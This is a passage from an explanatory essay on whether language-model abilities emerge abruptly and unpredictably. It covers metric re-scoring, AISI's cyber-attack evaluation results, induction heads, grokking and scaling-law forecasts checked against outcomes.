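Du et al. apply the same reasoning to LaMDA. They calculate that guessing would give Brier scores of 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16 on the four tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored, and conclude that only the largest LaMDA did better. If so, the smooth curves mostly show smaller models learning to spread probability across the options, and the ability itself still appears only in the largest model. This conclusion depends on Schaeffer and colleagues having divided the Brier score by the number of options, which Du et al. infer because one of the plotted values would otherwise be too low.

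They raise a similar problem with another team's finding that the loss on correct options falls smoothly on almost every BIG-Bench task. A model can assign higher probability to both correct and incorrect options as it gets better at predicting the kind of text they contain. That team had also observed the loss on incorrect options falling, and the two losses separated only near the end of training.

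The flat stretch on MMLU, one of the two examinations, is unlikely to be due to a shortage of questions. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so a guessing model's score typically varies by chance by only about 0.4 of a percentage point. However, Du et al. re-scored only the examinations and marked the mathematical problems by exact match. Their results also show a bend, after which scores climb gradually. This is evidence for a threshold below which an ability is absent, but not for a true discontinuity.

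### Steps and completions in a simulated attack

What testers report an AI system can do depends a good deal on the metric they choose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI systems, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, which an AI agent has to break through in 32 steps. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the agent starts with no passwords and must cross about 20 machines to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

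In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported both how often models completed the whole attack and how many steps they completed on average. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The completion counts show a new ability, while the step averages show an increase from half of the attack to about two-thirds.

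Three complete attempts account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, and its other seven attempts averaged about 18. That is not far above Opus 4.6's average, so much of the gain in the average came from the three complete attempts.

These results also allow a rough check of the p^L formula. If an agent completes each step with the same probability and an attempt ends at the first failure, an average of 16 steps implies a success rate of about 95.3 per cent per step, and an average of 22 implies about 97.6 per cent. At those rates, the formula predicts that the first agent would finish about 22 per cent of its attempts and the second about 46 per cent, but the first finished none and the second 30 per cent. Ten attempts per agent are too few to reject the formula, though it overestimated both agents. This may be because some steps are harder than others and agents tend to stall at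 the same few.

A step count depends on where AISI's researchers decided each step ends, and a simple count gives a routine network scan the same weight as a difficult piece of reverse engineering. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a coarser scale for the same attack, grouping the 32 steps into nine milestones. Both metrics also depend on how long the agent may keep trying. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as it approached that limit.

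Completion rates from ten attempts are also noisy. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 2 out of 10. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported 3 out of 10 for GPT-5.5 in May, and 6 out of 10 for Mythos Preview. An agent with a true completion rate of 45 per cent would get 3 or fewer in about a quarter of batches of ten, and 6 or more in another quarter. The rise from 3 to 6 could therefore be luck, although the May tests may also have differed in other ways.

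Before April, no model had completed a full attack, but counting steps showed that Opus 4.6 was getting halfway. That was a fair warning that a full attack might not be far off, though it didn't indicate when one would happen. On a separate set of cyber tasks, AISI tracks the length of task that models can complete, a gradual measure. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledged in May that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded that trend, and that it was unclear whether they had begun a faster one. In July AISI called the two models' gains "jumps". These results don't directly test the argument about scaling curves, because AISI compares successive models rather than different sizes of one model. They do show that a trend fitted to a gradual metric can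 still produce a poor forecast.

### Smooth curves and forecasts

Re-scoring considerably weakens the claim of abruptness for arithmetic, and probably for many of the multiple-choice tasks, subject to the objection about guessing. Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the metric explains the unpredictability. They write that with a suitable metric, models show "smooth, continuous, predictable" changes in performance.

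If the loss on a task follows a known curve, a forecaster can extend the curve to a larger model, convert the loss into p, the probability of getting each token right, and raise p to the power L, the number of tokens in the answer. This predicts the exact-match score, including the model size at which it will start to rise sharply.

The formula can be tested on GPT-3's published scores for three-digit addition. Since p^L equals e^(−L × loss), the negative logarithm of accuracy should follow the same power law as the loss, whatever L is. The scores of 8 per cent at 13 billion parameters and 80 per cent at 175 billion give an exponent of about −0.93. The same curve gives about half a per cent at 6 billion parameters and almost nothing below 3 billion. The smaller versions did score under 1 per cent, so one smooth curve reproduces the whole plot.

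But that is a retrodiction, because the curve uses the scores of the two largest models. A forecaster in 2020 with only the versions up to 6 billion parameters would have had to estimate the exponent from scores between zero and half a per cent, or from the loss on sums, which nobody had published as a forecasting tool. Exponents from scaling laws for ordinary text would not have worked, because they are nearer −0.1, and at that rate going from 8 to 80 per cent would take a model more than ten billion times larger. The loss on a particular task can fall much faster than the loss on all text, so a forecaster has to measure how fast it falls on that task.

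The paper's own tests have the same limit. Schaeffer and colleagues made and confirmed predictions, but only about how the scores of models that already existed would look under another metric or with more test data. They did not, for example, fit a curve to the scores of the three smaller GPT-3 models and check whether it gave the right score for the largest.

CSET notes that researchers applied the alternative metrics only after they had seen the jumps, which left open whether the metrics could predict performance at an untested scale. Edit distance and the Brier score already existed, but someone still had to know that they would be informative for a given task. That is easy for addition, where each correct digit can earn partial credit. CSET contrasts addition with a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups of researchers with and without a language model spent hundreds of hours drawing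 up plans for biological attacks. No obvious smooth measure would predict the scale at which a model starts to help with such work.

Wei had the same doubt. He wrote that a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if it let researchers predict the all-or-nothing score, but that he had seen no substantial evidence of this. In the 2022 paper, he and his co-authors had observed the loss improving in small models whose test scores were still near random, but this had not enabled them to predict when the scores would rise. He proposed testing the idea by using the accuracy and loss of a set of small models to predict the loss of a large one, then converting that into an exact-match score. Small errors in p grow when p is raised to a power, so the test could fail even if the loss is perfectly regular.

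If developers know the loss at which performance on a benchmark starts to improve, such as 2.2, they can use a scaling law to estimate how much compute the next model will need to reach it. But they learn this threshold only when some model crosses it, and Du et al. warn that loss values from different training texts are not directly comparable. Before the first crossing, developers would have had only a flat curve. The early improvement in the Brier score would not have helped much if it came from models learning to spread probability more evenly across the answers.

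The mirage argument is relevant to unpredictability because it identifies measurements that forecasters had been discarding. It provides a method that someone might use to forecast an ability, and some reason to expect the method to work where an answer divides naturally into tokens. Showing that the abilities are predictable would require a record of forecasts made before the larger models existed, and the 2023 paper does not contain one.

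### Answers are not mechanisms

Re-scoring does not test the emergence claim, because it uses only the model's answers, while the claim is about how properties of the whole network relate to its parameters. For example, whether the score curve is smooth or sharp does not show whether the network has formed a new and compact way of doing addition.

Schaeffer and colleagues open with Anderson's essay, but define emergent abilities as sharp and unpredictable changes in a model's outputs. Their argument is consistent under that definition. They overreach slightly when they attribute the jumps to the metric rather than to "fundamental changes in models with scale". They did not look inside any model, so they could not have detected a fundamental change unless it also affected the scores.

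Zhao distinguishes an apparent jump produced by a metric from the formation of a new mechanism inside a network. He says evidence for a mechanism should include interventions, such as disabling part of the network and checking whether the ability disappears. He recommends replacing exact match with a continuous score as an early check before claiming emergence. A jump that disappears under the continuous score may be a product of the scoring, but it could still accompany a new mechanism.

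### "Debunked"

Popular accounts had already exaggerated in the other direction. CSET cites a voiceover on the American television programme *60 Minutes* that said some AI systems were "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". No scientific definition of emergence had included models teaching themselves.

In December 2023 the Science Committee of the US House of Representatives went too far the opposite way. CSET reports that the committee, relying on the mirage paper, wrote in a letter that the 2022 paper on emergent abilities had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". The mirage paper's abstract does claim that emergent abilities disappear with different metrics or better statistics, but the paper also warns readers not to conclude that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

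The re-scoring also did not overturn the 2022 paper's main finding that large models do well on some tests where small ones get almost nothing right. A legislator would probably care most about whether a larger model might have a dangerous ability that its developer had not foreseen. The smooth improvement in edit distance on addition as models grow is weak evidence about that, and the word "debunked" could easily have led a reader to think the question was settled.

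## Experiments that watch an ability form during training

Re-scoring cannot fill the gaps between model sizes, because nobody trained the models in between. But during training, a network changes slightly with every update to its parameters, and researchers can save copies, called checkpoints, as often as they like and test each one. Small networks also take little enough computation to train dozens of times from different random seeds, which are numbers that determine a network's starting parameters and usually the order in which it sees its training data.

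Tracking an ability during training lets researchers test abruptness and predictability separately. Closely spaced checkpoints show how quickly the ability arrives and whether its score passes through intermediate values. To test predictability, a researcher can look for a warning sign in one set of runs, write down a rule based on it, then train new networks and count how often the rule is right. These experiments track the ability over training time, not model size, so an ability that arrives suddenly during training may still improve gradually across finished models of increasing size.

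### Induction heads

GPT-3 and most later language models are transformers, which are networks of stacked layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which give each earlier token a weight and bring information from those tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and the model later reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley".

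The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. Suppose each word is one token. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Dursley" now holds a record that the token before it was "Mrs". When the model reaches the second "Mrs", the induction head gives most of its attention weight to positions whose record matches the current token. Here that is the position of "Dursley", so the head makes "Dursley" more likely to come next. The rule works for any pair of tokens, so researchers can test for it by giving a model a random sequence twice in a row and measuring how much weight each head gives to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence.

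Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much better each one predicted tokens later in a text. They subtracted the loss on the 500th token of a passage from the loss on the 50th. Early in training, this gap was below 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to roughly 0.4, where it stayed. A gap of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the later position, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window, and for a while the overall loss fell visibly faster.

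The new mechanism also made some predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, "Mrs Potter" first appears after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", and during the change the models became worse at predicting "Potter" there.

This is good evidence of abruptness, and the metric argument does not undermine it, because a difference between two losses gives partial credit. But it does not show a discontinuity. For their small models, Olsson and colleagues saved 200 checkpoints, one for roughly every 50 million tokens. The change happened between about 1 and 3 billion tokens, so some 40 checkpoints fall in that range and show the score rising. For the larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, they saved checkpoints at doubling intervals. At most one of these falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, so those plots can't show whether the score rose steadily across that range or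 jumped within it.

Later experiments on small transformers found the same coincidence. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss on an artificial task dropped suddenly to almost zero as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99 per cent. The individual heads may still change gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes controlled experiments in which many heads slowly developed induction-like behaviour. The sudden change appeared only in the sum of their contributions.

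Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture to shift the jump. One-layer transformers never made the jump, as expected if it requires heads in two layers. Each position has a vector called a key, which helps determine how much weight a head gives to that position. The researchers let each head blend a position's key with the key of the position before it, so that one layer could do what normally takes two. With this change, one-layer models made the jump and two-layer models made it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small, fully trained attention-only models eliminated almost all of the gain from reading further into a text. For large models, the evidence that induction heads cause most of this gain is only correlational.

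### Grokking and hidden progress

Power and colleagues (2022) reported an even longer delay followed by a sudden improvement, which they called grokking. The standard example is modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Researchers train a small network on some of the possible sums and keep the rest for testing. The network soon gets all its training sums right, apparently by memorising them, while its accuracy on the unseen sums stays near chance. If training continues for long enough, accuracy on the unseen sums rises sharply. The loss on those sums also drops sharply, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the sudden improvement.

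Barez and colleagues recount how Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out what was happening during the plateau. Nanda's team first analysed a finished network and found that it added numbers using trigonometric identities, which suit clock arithmetic because adding two numbers on a clock face amounts to adding two angles. They then defined progress measures, quantities calculated from a network's internals that change smoothly as this mechanism forms, and calculated them for the earlier checkpoints. The general solution had been growing throughout the plateau, while the network still relied on memorised answers. The test score jumped when the general solution was complete and training removed the memorised one.

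Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, also credits Barak and colleagues (2022) with establishing hidden progress. Barak and colleagues studied networks learning parity, the task of telling whether certain bits in a string contain an odd or even number of ones.

A forecaster who saw only the test score during grokking would have no reason to expect the jump, but one who also had the progress measures could watch the mechanism form. A flat test score is therefore weak evidence that nothing is changing inside the network. But Nanda and colleagues built their measures from a network that had already succeeded, so their result explains the jump in hindsight, and someone training such a network for the first time would not have known which quantities to track.

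One explanation of grokking treats it as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one, which differ in how efficiently they use the network's parameters. Barez and colleagues report that this explanation predicted two new effects before experiments confirmed them, including "ungrokking", in which a network loses the general solution it had learned.

There is some evidence that internal changes also come before gains in performance in language models. Barez and colleagues describe one study in which attention patterns that follow sentence structure formed before scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing those patterns delayed the improvement. In another, the circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau in factual knowledge, which then improved rapidly.

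### Forecasts from the training settings

A developer would ideally know when a change will happen before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tested how far two settings determine when induction heads form. Context size is the number of tokens in each training passage, and batch size is the number of passages the network processes before each update. The researchers trained transformers with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text and saved 30 checkpoints of each. They also used models of up to 7 billion parameters that others had trained. They fitted the formula

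U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where U is the number of updates before induction heads begin to form, B is the batch size, C is the context size and T is a constant, about 574,000. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by about 23 per cent but increases the number of tokens by about 55 per cent.

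The predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.986. Model size made no significant difference, so a two-layer model with 50 million parameters and a model more than a hundred times as large should acquire induction heads at about the same point if trained with the same settings. In six of the settings, the researchers trained three networks from different seeds, and the times agreed closely.

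The formula uses only information available before training, but Aoyama and colleagues fitted it to the same runs whose timing it describes. They do not report fixing the formula and then predicting runs with new settings. A high correlation across such varied settings can also hide a sizeable error in any one of them. So far, the formula describes the timing of past runs unusually well, and other developers could easily use it to forecast new ones.

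Aoyama and colleagues also studied whether induction heads form at all. An induction head is useful only if tokens recur and the same token tends to follow each time. The researchers generated artificial text from word-pair statistics and varied its frequency (how often a token recurred after being followed by a different one) and reliability (how often the same follower appeared the next time). When reliability was only 10 per cent, induction heads never formed, however frequent the repetition. When a tenth of the tokens were such recurrences, they formed once reliability reached 30 per cent. A developer could therefore estimate from the training text whether to expect induction heads.

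A formula for when an ability emerges in one kind of training can be badly wrong for another. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training a simplified transformer on a minimal task could move its parameters in only 19 independent directions, and found that three of these accounted for the induction head. The time until the head emerged grew with the square of the context length, but in the web-text experiments, longer contexts brought induction heads after fewer updates. One likely reason is that a longer passage of ordinary text contains more repetition to learn from, whereas in an artificial recall task extra length mainly makes the right token harder to find. Aoyama and colleagues offer this explanation for a similar conflict with another study.

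### Forecasts for a single run

The settings formula gives the same answer for every network trained with the same settings, although the networks vary somewhat with the random seed. Howe tried to predict that variation in an unreviewed, single-author preprint from 2026. He trained the networks on one consumer graphics card. He committed his rules and predictions to a public repository before running the tests, but did not file them with an outside registry.

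Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their random seeds, on an invented language with repeated stretches of text. He counted the ability as present once a network was better at predicting repeated text by a fixed margin in the loss, which happened between 5,650 and 7,400 updates into training. His warning sign was the previous-token head, which has to work before the induction head can. He counted the warning as triggered when a head in the first layer gave, on average, at least a tenth of its attention weight to the token just before the current one.

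The networks triggered the alarm in almost the same order as they acquired the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would be a perfect match. The alarm came a median of 975 updates before the ability, about 15 per cent of the training up to that point. Howe also tried a rule based on the training loss, with the best possible threshold chosen in hindsight. Its rank correlation was the same, but its median warning was only 50 updates, so it detected the change when it was already under way. A high rank correlation is therefore not enough to show that a forecast is useful, because it does not measure how early the forecast comes.

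He then used 15 of the networks to calibrate a prediction that the ability would arrive between 825 and 1,125 updates after the alarm. The table shows the results for this rule and for a later version based on proportions. In the three tests after the first row, he fixed the rule before training new networks with settings or a language he had not used previously.

| What was new | Rule | Correct intervals | False alarms |
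|---|---|---|---|
| Only the seeds | Fixed delay | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider network, less repetition | Fixed delay | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Different invented language | Fixed delay | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Different learning rate | Proportional delay | 5 of 5 | None |

The false alarms come from networks in which Howe had made the ability impossible, either by removing all repetition from the training text or by using only one layer.

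These results are impressive for an ability that arrives abruptly, but the problem was fairly easy. Someone who had seen a few of the original runs could have guessed 6,500 updates for every new run and been off by at most 900. Howe's interval is 300 updates wide, about a sixth of the original range of 1,750. The blind tests are also small, so intervals that were right only three-quarters of the time would still have about a one-in-four chance of being right in at least nine of ten runs.

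Howe then tried to make his own rule fail. In the original language, each token depended only on the one before it, so a previous-token head was useful only when text repeated, which is why the blocked networks never triggered the alarm. He built a second language in which the best prediction depended on the last two tokens, making a previous-token head useful even without repetition. The alarm then went off in all 10 networks that could not develop induction heads, because the precursor had formed for another reason.

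He fixed this by raising the alarm only when the previous-token head had formed and the network had also begun to get slightly better at copying. This rule gave no false alarms in the 10 blocked networks. In 10 unblocked ones, it ranked the arrival times perfectly, with a median warning of 1,900 updates. The slight improvement in copying, on its own, triggered alarms too early in 2 of those 10 networks.

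Predicting the ability a fixed delay after the alarm failed too. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, the delay became 2.27 times as long. Halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs, he found that the alarm had come about 84 per cent of the way to the ability, whatever the settings. His revised rule therefore predicts that the ability will appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the update number of the alarm, so an alarm at update 5,000 would predict the ability between updates 5,550 and 6,800. Howe has no tested explanation for the constant proportion, and the only blind test supporting it used five networks.

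The precursor also comes first in language models that other groups trained. Howe examined Pythia, a family of models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. At 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score had reached 0.37, but the models were barely better at repeated text than at new text. By the next public checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, they had both the induction head and the ability. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, had the precursor but not the ability at 1 billion tokens, and had the ability by the next checkpoint, at 21 billion. These checkpoints confirm the order of events but are much too far apart to test a forecast of when the ability appears.

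### When the outcome depends on chance

The ability eventually appeared in every network that Howe had not blocked from learning it. He therefore tested forecasts of when it would appear, but he tested forecasts of whether it would appear only against networks in which he had made it impossible. Some abilities appear in one training run but not in another with identical settings, and his tests did not cover such cases.

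Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained transformers of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 different seeds at each size, then tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some networks solving most of the longer sums and others almost none. As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose fairly gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

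A plot can show a sudden jump even when the chance of success rises gradually with model size. Suppose that chance is 5, 30, 70 and 95 per cent at four successive sizes. A developer who trains one model at each size will see two failures followed by two successes 44 per cent of the time, which looks like a threshold between the second and third sizes. The jump will come one size earlier 19 per cent of the time, and one size later another 19 per cent. The plots that started the debate had one model at each size, so they could not show whether a different seed would have moved the jump.

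All-or-nothing scoring could create such clusters. To check, Zhao and colleagues gave each answer a continuous error score, the highest loss on any of its tokens, and averaged the scores over the test, but the two clusters remained. Partial credit therefore does not remove the abruptness here, because each network either learned the general method or did not. Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold. Networks with one layer never generalised to longer sums, however wide they were. Successful runs first appeared at three layers, though most runs succeeded only at larger sizes.

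They looked for the same pattern in larger language models. Training these from scratch 80 times would have been too expensive, so they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, the 57-subject examination. When questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the smaller model's 80 runs split into two clusters, one near zero and the other at or above 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. The larger model's runs all scored around or above that level. The smaller model's runs also formed clusters when measured by loss instead of accuracy, and a single cluster was very unlikely according to a statistical test (p < 0.001).

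This experiment is less relevant to new abilities than it may seem. The runs near zero had not learned to answer in multiple-choice form, so the clusters mainly separate models that learned the format from models that did not. Randomising a few layers of a trained model is only a rough substitute for training a new one. The addition experiment is cleaner, but its networks are tiny.

The clusters limit how well scale can predict an ability. If 30 per cent of runs at some size succeed, the best forecast from size alone is a 30 per cent chance that the developer's one model will have the ability. A precursor that appears during training might distinguish successful runs from unsuccessful ones, but Zhao and colleagues did not look for one. Chance matters more for some abilities than for others. Aoyama and colleagues' three seeds agreed closely, and Barez and colleagues cite a study of language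 models in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages across seeds, though a few runs differed substantially.

### Large models and unknown precursors

The induction-head experiments show more clearly than any plot of finished models that a change can be abrupt without being unpredictable. The change is abrupt even under a continuous metric, but a forecaster who knows the training settings can estimate roughly when it will happen, and inspecting the network as well can narrow the estimate for a particular run. Whether the circuit is also emergent in the physicists' sense depends on how compactly it describes what the network does, not on how quickly it formed.

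Researchers could make this forecast because they had already analyzed the mechanism and knew that the previous-token head forms first. Howe acknowledges that most abilities that worry safety researchers have no known precursor. To find one, someone would first need a model with the ability, then have to identify the circuit responsible and work out how it formed. That would help forecast the ability in later models, but not in the first model to acquire it.

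Looking for general signs of progress instead has not worked well. Howe analysed 466 grokking runs before turning to language models. In one group, no rule could keep false alarms below 5 per cent, because networks that would never generalise showed more apparent progress than successful ones did before succeeding. He also tried a warning signal that required no knowledge of the mechanism. At first it gave 34,200 updates of warning, but in a later test it raised false alarms on new runs and turned out to detect mostly his own changes to the training.

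Developers of frontier models usually train one very large model at a time, so they have no repeated runs on which to calibrate an interval, and no copies with an ability deliberately blocked on which to measure false alarms. Howe suggests that developers could build a library of blocked runs. Results from smaller models would help only if the relationship between precursor and ability stayed the same at the new scale and settings, and his own fixed delay did not hold when the learning rate changed.

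The length of the warning also matters. Olsson and colleagues estimate that induction heads form about 1 to 2 per cent of the way through a large model's training. If the precursor again appeared after 84 per cent of the time the ability took to form, the warning would last less than half of one per cent of the run. For an ability that formed near the end of training, the same proportion would give a warning of about a sixth of the run, but nobody has shown that it holds for any other ability.

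Induction heads became famous as an explanation for how models learn from examples in a prompt, but later work that Aoyama and colleagues cite found that a different set of heads does most of the learning from solved examples, the kind of ability for which GPT-3 became known. An accurate forecast of when induction heads form might therefore be a poor forecast of when a model gains that ability. An ability can also disappear after it arrives. In Howe's measurements, the smallest Pythia model's induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 later in training, so a single check soon after a predicted arrival would have overstated what the finished model could do.

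Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all demonstrations of internal early warnings are retrospective. Howe's preprint is a rare exception, but it covers one ability in two-layer networks. Barez and colleagues also conclude that researchers have not shown that the quantitative findings on grokking transfer to the training of large language models. Grokking networks see a small set of examples many times, usually with a strong penalty on large parameters, while a language model sees most of its text only once or a few times.

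## Forecasts of AI abilities checked against results

The direct way to check the unpredictability claim is to compare written forecasts with what happened, as Howe did with his alarms for induction heads. A curve plotted afterwards may suggest why forecasting would be hard, but it contains no forecasts to check.

In a fair test, the forecast specifies a quantity and a date precisely enough that nobody can later dispute whether it came true. The test also needs a baseline to compare the forecast with. Suppose the best model scores 40 per cent on a benchmark, a forecaster predicts 50 per cent in a year, and the result is 60 per cent. The forecast was off by 10 points, but assuming no change would have been off by 20. If scores had been rising by 20 points a year, though, extending that trend would have given exactly the right result, and the forecast would look much worse.

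Forecasters usually answer yes-or-no questions with a probability. The Brier score also works for these forecasts, as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A forecaster who gives an event a 5 per cent chance scores 0.0025 if it doesn't happen and about 0.90 if it does. A forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25 on every question. One bad score is weak evidence against a forecaster, because events with a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in twenty. Judging a forecaster therefore takes many resolved questions.

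Few forecasts of AI abilities have been checked against results. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, that the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration". Language models drafted the review, and researchers checked and revised it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues also note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score near the maximum. A benchmark may therefore saturate before a long-range forecast about it can be checked.

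Many published predictions are weaker evidence than true forecasts. Researchers fit a formula to small models, then check it against larger models that already exist. This held-out test is better than retrodiction because the formula is fitted without the larger models' scores. But the researchers can see those scores, and they are more likely to publish a method that matches them.

### Extrapolating from smaller models

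OpenAI made a forecast in advance for GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), researchers fitted the formula

L = a × C^b + k

to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. L is the loss and C is the compute, as before, b is negative, and k is a floor that the loss approaches but never goes below. The formula closely predicted GPT-4's loss on the company's own program code, which was not in the training data.

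OpenAI also used smaller models to predict GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass automatic tests. OpenAI split the problems into six groups by difficulty, averaged the logarithm of the pass rate within each group, and fitted a power law to the results of models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Using logarithms makes improvements at very low pass rates visible. OpenAI registered the predictions before GPT-4's training finished, using only information available before it started. It published the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It reported that the other five predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

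So people with access to a well-controlled series of smaller models could predict at least one useful ability across a thousandfold increase in compute. However, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and the method needs several small models whose pass rates are high enough to measure. The forecast didn't cover the case Wei and colleagues had in mind, a task on which every small model scores zero. GPT-4 also reversed a trend on hindsight neglect, a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was wise, regardless of whether it paid off. OpenAI's earlier models had become worse at this task as they improved in general, but GPT-4 did much better.

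*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PassUntil, a method for measuring abilities when scores are stuck at zero. A model keeps answering a question until it has given a set number of correct answers, and its estimated pass rate is the number of correct answers divided by the number of attempts. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would almost certainly score zero on a normal test, but PassUntil would find its first success after about 10,000 attempts and give a nonzero estimate.

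With these finer scores, Hu and colleagues fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and predicted how well a model with 2.4 billion parameters would write code. They report that they made the prediction before training started and missed by only 0.05 per cent. This was a much shorter extrapolation than OpenAI's. On some other tasks, performance rose faster than the standard formula allowed, so the finer scores did not always produce a curve that they could extend. The method also requires a computer to check thousands of answers with little computation.

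Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied pass-at-k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time solves the problem 63 per cent of the time when it gets 100 attempts. They used models trained with less compute to predict the scores of the one trained with the most, and the accuracy of the predictions depended partly on k. In these held-out tests, three kinds of formula did about equally well: one based on compute, one on model size and training data, and one on the probability a model gave to a reference solution.

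Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated over the number of prompts instead of the size of the model. A developer might test a model on a few thousand prompts and then release it to people who will enter many millions. The researchers estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a given harmful response, measured how the highest of these probabilities grew as they tried more prompts, and extended the trend. Their forecasts held over increases of up to a thousandfold in the number of prompts. The method helps a developer who already has a model and knows which behaviour to look for, but it does not predict what the next model will be able to do.

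### Using other tests, or a little training

When scores on one test are flat, a forecaster can still look at other tests. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the published scores of about 100 models from many developers and found that a few underlying quantities accounted for most of the differences between models. They assumed that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into these quantities. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict the score on a chosen task from the quantities.

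For several supposedly emergent abilities, S-shaped curves fitted to weaker models' results predicted how stronger models performed. The same approach predicted how well models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, from tests that involved no such tasks. These predictions were also checked on held-out data. The approach needs enough models scoring above the floor on the chosen task to establish how that task relates to the others.

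Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied how to forecast whether a larger model will do better at a task when every existing model scores at chance level. They found that fine-tuning, or extra training on the task, makes the ability appear at a smaller scale. They varied the amount of fine-tuning, measured how much this changed the scale at which the ability appeared, and used the results to estimate that scale for a model with no fine-tuning.

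They tested this on four benchmarks where larger public models already scored above the floor, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems. In some cases the method correctly predicted whether a model with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. This is the most direct answer so far to Wei's point that a forecaster cannot extrapolate from flat scores. But fourfold is a short range, since PaLM's two largest versions were about ninefold apart in compute. The method also needs examples of the task to train on, which may be hard to find, or unwise to assemble, when the task is dangerous.

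### Why a score is harder to predict than the loss

A model's loss predicts some scores much better than others. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the wrong answer choices. They scored five families of models, including checkpoints from during training, on twelve benchmarks and measured how closely the result on each question followed training compute.

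On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct option, out of everything it could have written, had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions. Dividing the probability of the correct option by the total probability of all the options, as a multiple-choice test effectively does, reduced that share to 40 per cent. Converting the result into the Brier score made almost no further difference, but converting it into right-or-wrong marks lowered the correlations again. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

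Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.020 and the only wrong option 0.015, and a larger model gives them 0.040 and 0.050. The probability of the correct option doubles, so the loss on it falls as a scaling law would predict. But the probability of the wrong option rises more, so the larger model gets wrong a question that the small model got right. Both options became more likely, which is the effect Du et al. had described.

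Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such reversals need not cancel out over a whole test, because the mark on each question depends on which option has the highest probability, and moving probability from one wrong option to another may or may not change the mark. They found that wrong options usually gain probability as models grow, which gives forecasters a trend to fit. But for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude, and Schaeffer and colleagues left open whether anyone could extrapolate it for each question.

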